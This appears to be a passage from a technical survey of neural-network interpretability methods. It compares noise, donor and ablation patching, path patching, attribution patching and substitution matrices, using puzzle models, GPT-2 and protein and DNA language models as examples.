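Rodrigues and Kang tested 250 pairs of mazes and 250 pairs of Sudokus, replacing the state of the whole grid at one of the 16 passes, numbered 0 to 15. On mazes, clean runs produced a valid path 92.0% of the time. A donor L state lowered this by 43 to 56 percentage points from pass 4 onwards, and they report the same range in their appendix for every pass they tested. A donor H state lowered it by only 0.8 points at pass 4 and had little effect until the last pass, where the drop was 26 points.

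On Sudoku the roles were reversed. A donor L state lowered cell accuracy by 2.3 points at pass 4 and by 0.1 at the last pass, while a donor H state lowered it by 60.6 and 66.7 points. With the donor H state at the last pass, the model got only 11.6% of the target's cells right. Two unrelated Sudoku solutions agree in about one cell in nine (11.1%), so this is the accuracy you would expect if the model had switched to the donor's grid. The outputs also shifted towards the donor's constraints, and the model even overwrote some of the target's clues.

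Setting L to zero for a single pass never lowered the score by more than 4.5 points, so HRM can evidently rebuild a missing L state, probably because the puzzle enters every L update. It recovers much less well from an L state that belongs to another maze. The loss of valid paths doesn't by itself prove that HRM began to draw the donor's route, since a mixture of information from two mazes could also break a path. Counting the output cells that lie on the donor's route would distinguish these explanations.

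None of this measures how far a disturbance spreads between cells. Suppose each cell's L vector records only whether that cell is on the route. Replacing the whole L state then replaces the whole route, but noise at one cell affects only that cell. Now suppose the L state is identical in every maze but each cell strongly affects all the others. A donor state would then change nothing, while noise at one cell would affect every cell. Neither result can confirm or refute the other, because donor patching tests what information a state contains and noise patching tests how far a disturbance spreads.

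An experimenter could combine the two by inserting the donor's vector at a single cell and measuring the change at every other cell. This takes as many runs as noise with one draw per cell. The inserted vector is one that HRM produces, but the experimenter would have to match the cells, for example by replacing a junction's vector with one from another junction.

The donor state can also come from the same puzzle at a different pass. On Sudoku, moving the H state from pass 9, 12 or 15 back to pass 2 raised final accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points. Moving the state from pass 10 forward to passes 13 to 15 lowered it by 0.2 to 0.6 points. These effects are small, but they fit the idea that H holds a draft that improves over time.

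In language models, the choice of donor determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Activations from an Italian version of the prompt help locate where the model stores the language. Activations from "The Louvre is in" help locate where it handles the landmark, whereas noise would disturb both the language and the landmark at once.

### A count that moves with one object

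Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, give an example of content moving with an activation patch. They trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, which it did with 100% accuracy. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and keeps one vector for each image patch, plus an extra vector from which it reads the answer.

Huang and Chang ran a model on two images, one containing objects A and B and the other containing only A. In the one-object run, they replaced A's vector at a middle layer with A's vector from the two-object run. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, and the reverse swap changed it from 2 to 1. Object A looked the same in both images, so its vector must have carried information about the rest of the scene.

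Adding noise to A's vector might also have changed the answer, but that wouldn't have shown that the vector held information about B. The evidence for that is that the answer moved towards the source image's count in both directions.

However, the vector didn't carry an exact count. When Huang and Chang took the rectangle's vector from an image with three or four objects and put it into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose to 2 and no further. Adding the vector of one square from the four-object image raised it to 3 at some layers, but no combination they tried gave 4. They found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

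Linear probes would have missed much of this. In the middle layers, copying an object's vector changed the answer, but probes recovered the count from such vectors poorly. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the vectors no longer had any effect.

### Zero, mean and optimal ablation

An ablation replaces a state with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the state's average over many inputs. Li and Janson's *Optimal ablation for interpretability* introduces optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage on average. The experimenter finds this constant by gradient descent.

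Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. It deletes information the network was using, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. Gaussian noise is only a partial ablation by their definition, because the original state remains in the sum.

In the earlier example of a source vector with two numbers, noise moves the target by about 4 on average, almost entirely through the number that is always 0 in normal operation. Mean ablation sets both numbers to 0 and moves the target by only about 0.08, all of it from the lost information.

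Li and Janson compared the methods in GPT-2 small on the task about John and Mary. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation, and 17.7% as much as borrowing the state from a random prompt. All four remove the same information, so most of the damage from the other three came from what they put in its place. Optimal ablation's ranking of the components was also the closest to the ranking from a careful swap of names, with a correlation of .907, compared with .590 for zero ablation.

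These figures come from one task in one language model, but they are a reason to treat zero ablation in HRM with care. Updated HRM states all have the same length, so the later modules never receive a vector of zeros from an update. The mean would also be shorter than a normal state, and rescaling it to the usual length might help.

Ablating one cell produces a complete row of an impact matrix in a single run, while noise needs more than one. The row shows how much the rest of the computation depends on the information at that cell. Optimal ablation first requires a search for the constant that replaces the cell's value. In mazes, it is also unclear which cells should share a constant, since the same grid position may be a wall in one maze and a junction in the next.

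### How path patching isolates a route

Path patching separates the routes that a single entry in the impact matrix combines. Take three sites, A, B and C, in two small networks:

| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.5A | A + 4B |
| Second network | 0.5A | 6B |

Raising A by 1 raises C by 3 in both networks. To isolate the direct route, the experimenter lets C receive the raised value of A but holds B at its clean value. C now rises by 1 in the first network and doesn't change in the second, where A acts on C only through B.

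*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching for attention heads in GPT-2 small. The experimenter first changes the output of one head, the sender, freezes all other heads at their clean values, and saves the value that a later head, the receiver, would have computed. The experimenter then reruns the original prompt, replacing only the receiver's value with the saved one, and measures the effect on the answer. The MLPs are recomputed while the heads are frozen, so the "direct" route from sender to receiver may still pass through an MLP.

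The same technique would resolve the ambiguity in patching "H to H", because sending the noisy copy only to the H update isolates one route. An experimenter could also hold the cells between two points in a corridor at their clean values. If the far cell then stops responding, the disturbance had been travelling from cell to cell.

Measuring the direct change at every receiver takes one run per source. Tracing each change separately to the final answer takes another run for every source-receiver pair, or 6,480 runs for a Sudoku with a single noise draw.

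Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the technique to any set of routes. They treat a network as if each route had its own copy of the input. For example, the network

$$f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

contains $x$ four times, once for each route from input to output. The experimenter keeps the original input for the routes that supposedly matter and substitutes another input on the rest. If the explanation is complete, the output doesn't change.

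Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this to test a well-known account of how language models continue repeated text. After a passage that mentions "Nathan", a model given "N" again tends to predict "athan". In the simplest account, one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses these marks to find what followed "N" last time. The routes in this account explained 28.2% of the behaviour of a two-layer model, where 0% means doing no better than ignoring the later heads. A first revision, which let information from the same token also pass through other first-layer heads, raised this to 48.6%. The simple account described real heads but left out most of the routes that mattered. An impact matrix can't test completeness in this way, because it measures effects without first specifying an explanation to test.

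### Attribution patching

Testing every component of a large model takes a lot of compute, because each patch needs a separate run. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects from derivatives. Let $M$ be a single score computed from the output, such as the log of the right answer's probability. Let $a$ be an activation and $\delta$ the change that a patch would make to it. The true effect and the estimate are

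$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat\Delta = \nabla M \cdot \delta$$

where $\nabla M$ holds the derivatives of the score with respect to the activation. Two ordinary runs supply $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass, the calculation that finds derivatives during training, supplies every $\nabla M$.

The estimate assumes the response is linear, and Kramár and colleagues describe two ways this assumption can hide important components. In the first, an attention weight is already so close to 0 or 1 that a tiny change has no effect on it, although the full patch would shift it a lot. They fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using derivatives only for later steps.

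The second arises when two routes nearly cancel. If a component adds 10 to the score directly and subtracts 9 through another route, its total effect is 1. Overestimating the second route by 10% gives 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. To expose such cases, Kramár and colleagues block the derivatives through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate itself by adding the second-order term:

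$$\hat\Delta_2 = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top (\nabla^2 M)\,\delta$$

Here $\nabla^2 M$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the response. A second backward pass computes the product of this matrix with $\delta$, so the program never has to build the matrix itself. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into several steps and recalculate the derivatives at each one.

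For example, suppose $M(a) = a^3$ and the patch moves $a$ from 1 to 2. The true effect is 7. The first-order estimate is 3, the second-order estimate is 6, and two second-order steps give 6.75.

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on several language models. For the five components with the largest true effects, they measured the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | First-order | Second-order | Five second-order steps |
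|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

In Pythia, the changes were so large that a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. On factual recall, even five steps left an error of almost half the range. The correction is useful, but with errors this large it can't replace a real patch where the result matters.

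Such errors can distort a ranking. In GPT-2, an attention head that detects repeated tokens has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate to flag results that need checking. In Pythia, a threshold of 0.3 on this score caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had an error that large. Checking only the curvature of a component's own activation function doesn't work, because most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds.

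One drawback of attribution patching as a substitute for finite-noise patching is that each backward pass covers all sources but only one output score, whereas each noisy run covers all targets but only one source. Filling in an 81 × 81 Sudoku matrix therefore takes 81 backward passes, as many as the noisy runs needed with one noise draw per source. Attribution patching saves the most computation when there are many sources and one output.

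Second, a first-order estimate can't predict the average harm from random noise. The noise $\sigma\epsilon$ is as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, so $\nabla M \cdot \sigma\epsilon$ averages to zero. For weak noise and a smooth score, the average change comes from the second-order term:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[M(a+\sigma\epsilon) - M(a)\big] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial a_i^2}$$

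First derivatives can still estimate how large a typical change is, ignoring its sign.

### Source-target matrices from changed inputs

Other researchers build source-target matrices by changing the input instead of the internal states. Wu and colleagues did this with BERT by masking words. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (*Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, 2024) did it with ESM-2, a model trained to fill in missing amino acids in proteins. They replaced each amino acid with each of the 20 possible ones and recorded how the model's scores for all 20 changed at every position. They call the result a categorical Jacobian, although it uses complete substitutions rather than infinitely small changes.

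Each pair of positions then has a 20 × 20 table of changes. Zhang and colleagues centred the values, then reduced each table to the square root of the sum of its squared values, which gives one number per pair, as in an impact matrix. They also made the matrix symmetric, because contact between two amino acids is mutual.

Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues applied a similar method to models of DNA and RNA in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements* (2025). They replaced each nucleotide with each of the three alternatives in turn and recorded, at every other position, the largest change in the log-odds of any nucleotide.

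A substitution is usually a more natural change than noise, because the model has seen every amino acid and nucleotide in training. It takes more runs than a single noise draw per site, with up to 20 per position in a protein and three in RNA. It also can't isolate an internal state, because the effect of a changed input passes through the whole network. A substitution matrix for HRM therefore couldn't compare H with L.

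### Removing the row and column background

Bright rows and columns in a raw matrix can hide a real link between two particular sites. Zhang and colleagues removed this background with the average product correction, which subtracts from each entry the value that its row and column would predict:

$$m'_{ij} = m_{ij} - \frac{\Big(\sum_k m_{ik}\Big)\Big(\sum_k m_{kj}\Big)}{\sum_{k,l} m_{kl}}$$

Suppose three sites have sensitivities of 1, 2 and 3, and the background for each pair is the product of the two. The raw matrix would be

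$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 2 & 4 & 6 \\ 3 & 6 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the correction would turn every entry into zero. Now add a real link of strength 3 between sites 1 and 2:

| Pair | Raw value | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 1.79 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | −0.86 |
| 2 and 3 | 6 | −0.43 |

Sites 2 and 3 have the largest raw value only because both are sensitive. After the correction, the linked pair comes first.

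The average product correction removes differences between both sources and targets, while the locality score removes only differences between sources. When the correction is applied to an impact matrix, the diagonal should be left out first, because large self-effects would inflate the predicted background. The correction can also erase a real finding. If a maze junction affects the whole route, its bright row is the result of interest, and the correction would remove most of it. Corrected matrices are suitable for finding specific links between pairs, but finding influential sites requires the raw matrix.

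Teng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL*, come closer to noise patching because they measure the change in the model's internal vectors. They found the categorical Jacobian too noisy for RNA, which has only four letters. Before measuring the change, they rescaled every dimension of the vectors to the same variance so that a few dimensions with very large values would not dominate the result. The activation change in HRM could have the same problem, because HRM fixes the length of each vector but not the variance of each of its 512 dimensions.

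### Checking a matrix against known contacts

Biologists can check these matrices against experiments. Zhang and colleagues did this for 1,431 proteins with known structures. For each protein of length $L$, they took the $L/2$ highest-scoring pairs more than 24 positions apart. On average, 80% of these pairs were in contact, compared with 67% for a linear model fitted to related proteins and 87% for a predictor trained to find contacts from the language model's attention.

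For RNA, Tomaz da Silva and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen real contact scores higher than a randomly chosen pair without contact. It exceeded .9 for most families. It was .92 for pseudoknots, where a loop pairs with another part of the molecule, and .8 for contacts outside the standard pairing rules.

In ESM-2, very small changes to the input hardly affected the output. Contact predictions improved as the changes grew, and complete substitutions worked best. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues likewise found that substitutions predicted contacts better than derivatives or masking the source did. These results support Miyanishi and Morimura's preference for finite changes over derivatives, but not their use of noise, because a substitution produces another plausible input.

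Simple baselines matter even with a known answer. Wu and colleagues used their BERT matrix to work out which word each word in a sentence depends on, then compared the result with linguists' annotations:

| Method | 1,000 varied sentences | Short news sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix from trained BERT | 41.7% | 58.6% |
| Link every word to the next one | 35.0% | 49.5% |
| Matrix from untrained BERT | 10.2% | 16.9% |

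The comparison with untrained BERT shows that the structure came from training. But the trained model's matrix was only 6.7 to 9.1 percentage points better than a rule that ignores the words, and Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the relations BERT had learned were simple and local.

Comparing a model's matrices with known contacts can also reveal patterns that come from the model's design. One family of DNA models predicts six nucleotides at a time, and its matrices have 6 × 6 blocks along the diagonal that don't correspond to anything in the molecule. Without that comparison, a reader could easily mistake these blocks for local interactions.

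The puzzle studies have no such ground truth. The rules of Sudoku specify which cells constrain one another, but not which of these constraints HRM uses at a given update. Even in biology, a mismatch between the matrix and the known structure is ambiguous. Models trained only on the human genome failed to reveal the structure of human transfer RNA, probably because they had never learned it rather than because the matrix misrepresented the models.

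Mazes would allow a partial check. An experimenter could block one cell, compute the new shortest path with an ordinary program, and see whether HRM's output changes at the cells where the path changed. This would test the input-output matrix but not the routes inside the network. To check those, researchers would need a network whose internal connections they had built themselves.

### Which probe suits which question?

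The costs below are for one puzzle or prompt, apart from the clean run:

| Question | Probe | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| How far does a disturbance at one site spread? | Finite noise | One run per site and noise draw |
| What content does a state carry? | Patch from another input | A suitable donor, and one run per patch |
| How much does the network need the information at a site? | Mean or optimal ablation | One run per site, plus a search for the optimal constant |
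| Which route does an effect take? | Path patching | Up to one extra run per source-target pair |
| Which of many components are worth testing? | Attribution patching | One extra run and one backward pass, plus any corrections |
| Which input positions depend on each other? | Substitution matrix with background correction | One run per position and alternative |
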